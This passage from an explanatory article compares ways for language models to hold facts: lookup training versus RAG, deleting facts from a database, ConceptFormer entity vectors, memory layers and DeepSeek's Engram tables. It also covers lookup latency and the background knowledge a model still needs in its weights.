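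For a 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2, lookup training also beat ordinary RAG on PopQA, 52.0% to 37.5%. RAG did better on T-REx, 75.8% to 58.7%, probably because its questions use sentences from the same Wikipedia articles that RAG searches. The comparison is imperfect because the RAG system used the original GPT-2, which had different training data.

The design makes facts much easier to delete. In a test with 200 invented authors, Zhao and colleagues removed the database entries for 5% of the data. The model kept its other abilities, and a statistical test could no longer distinguish it from one that had never learned those facts. When they used a leading method that changes the weights, the model lost some general ability. But deleting a database entry doesn't remove a fact that is also stored in the weights.

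The main extra work comes before training, when an 8-billion-parameter model has to mark up the whole corpus. Lookups also add tokens to training and to every answer. The largest model that Zhao and colleagues trained from scratch with lookups had 382 million parameters, so it is unknown whether this training works as well for models as large as current systems.

### Lookup tables inside the model

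Another option is to keep the lookup but give the model vectors instead of text. *ConceptFormer* (Barmettler, Bernstein and Rossetto, 2025) compresses an entity and its neighbours in Wikidata into one or more vectors and places them in the prompt next to the entity's name, without changing the language model. With a single vector per entity, a small GPT-2 model put the right object among its ten most probable answers up to three times as often as it did without the vector. This worked better than writing the triples out as text and used 130 times fewer tokens. However, a vector is only an approximate summary, and someone has to recompute it when the entity's facts change.

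Memory layers go further and put the table inside the network. A memory layer works like the feed-forward layer in the key-value account, but it has far more entries and uses only the few whose keys match best. If T is the set of best matches for a query vector q, the output is

Σ_{i∈T} αᵢ vᵢ, with αᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ) / Σ_{j∈T} exp(q·kⱼ).

Comparing q with every key would be slow, so designers build each key from two halves. With 1,000 possible first halves and 1,000 second halves, 2,000 comparisons are enough to search a million keys. Berges, Oğuz and colleagues at Meta used this method in *Memory Layers at Scale* (2024), with up to 128 billion parameters in the table. Their models outperformed ordinary ones trained with more than twice the computation, and the gains were largest on factual questions.

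Engram, introduced in the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026), chooses table rows by the words themselves. It uses a fixed formula to convert each short sequence of tokens, such as "Star Wars", into a row number, then adds the learned vector from that row to the model's internal vector. Because the row numbers depend only on the text, software can compute them in advance and fetch the rows from ordinary computer memory, which is cheaper than the memory on AI processors. A 27-billion-parameter model with Engram scored 3.4 points higher on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 5 points higher on a set of reasoning tasks than a mixture-of-experts model with the same number of parameters and the same computation. These gains suggest that the table also frees other layers for other work.

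The counting bound still applies to both designs because the table entries are parameters. The tables make it practical to have more parameters, but each one can still store only a limited amount. A row for "Star Wars" is a vector shaped by every training text that contained the phrase, so, unlike with a database, nobody can read the film's director or release date from it or correct either by replacing one value.

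### Response times and the knowledge a model still needs

A model answers fastest from its weights. A lookup takes longer because the model has to write a query, wait for the result and process it. At 100 tokens per second, writing a 40-token query takes 0.4 seconds. The search itself can be much faster, since simple queries took less than 10 milliseconds in tests by Arroyuelo and colleagues. When the store is a separate online service, the connection adds more delay than the search. *ToolWeaver* (2026) puts a typical call to an outside service at hundreds of milliseconds to several seconds. This delay recurs with each search an agent makes.

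| Design | Extra work for each answer | How to change a fact |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | None | Edit or retrain the weights |
| Model with a graph store | Write a query, wait, read the result | Replace a triple |
| Model trained to look facts up | The same, for each fact in the text | Replace a database entry |
| Vectors computed from a graph | Find the entity and load its vectors | Recompute the entity's vectors |
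| Memory layer or Engram | A table lookup inside the network | Train the table again |

A model that looks up facts in a store still needs knowledge in its weights. To answer "When did the first Star Wars film come out?", it has to know that "come out" refers to a release date and that "first" could mean first released (the 1977 film) or first in the story (*The Phantom Menace*). It also has to recognise that a question about today's mayor needs a current record and that arithmetic needs no lookup. Even the model in Houliston and colleagues' proof needs weights for every attribute and its wording.

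Background knowledge also helps a model detect errors. If a store returned 1877 as the release year of *Star Wars*, a model whose weights encode roughly when cinema began could flag the record instead of repeating it. But a model with outdated knowledge may reject a correct record because the two conflict. A system therefore has to decide when the store should override the model, depending on how complete and well maintained the store is.
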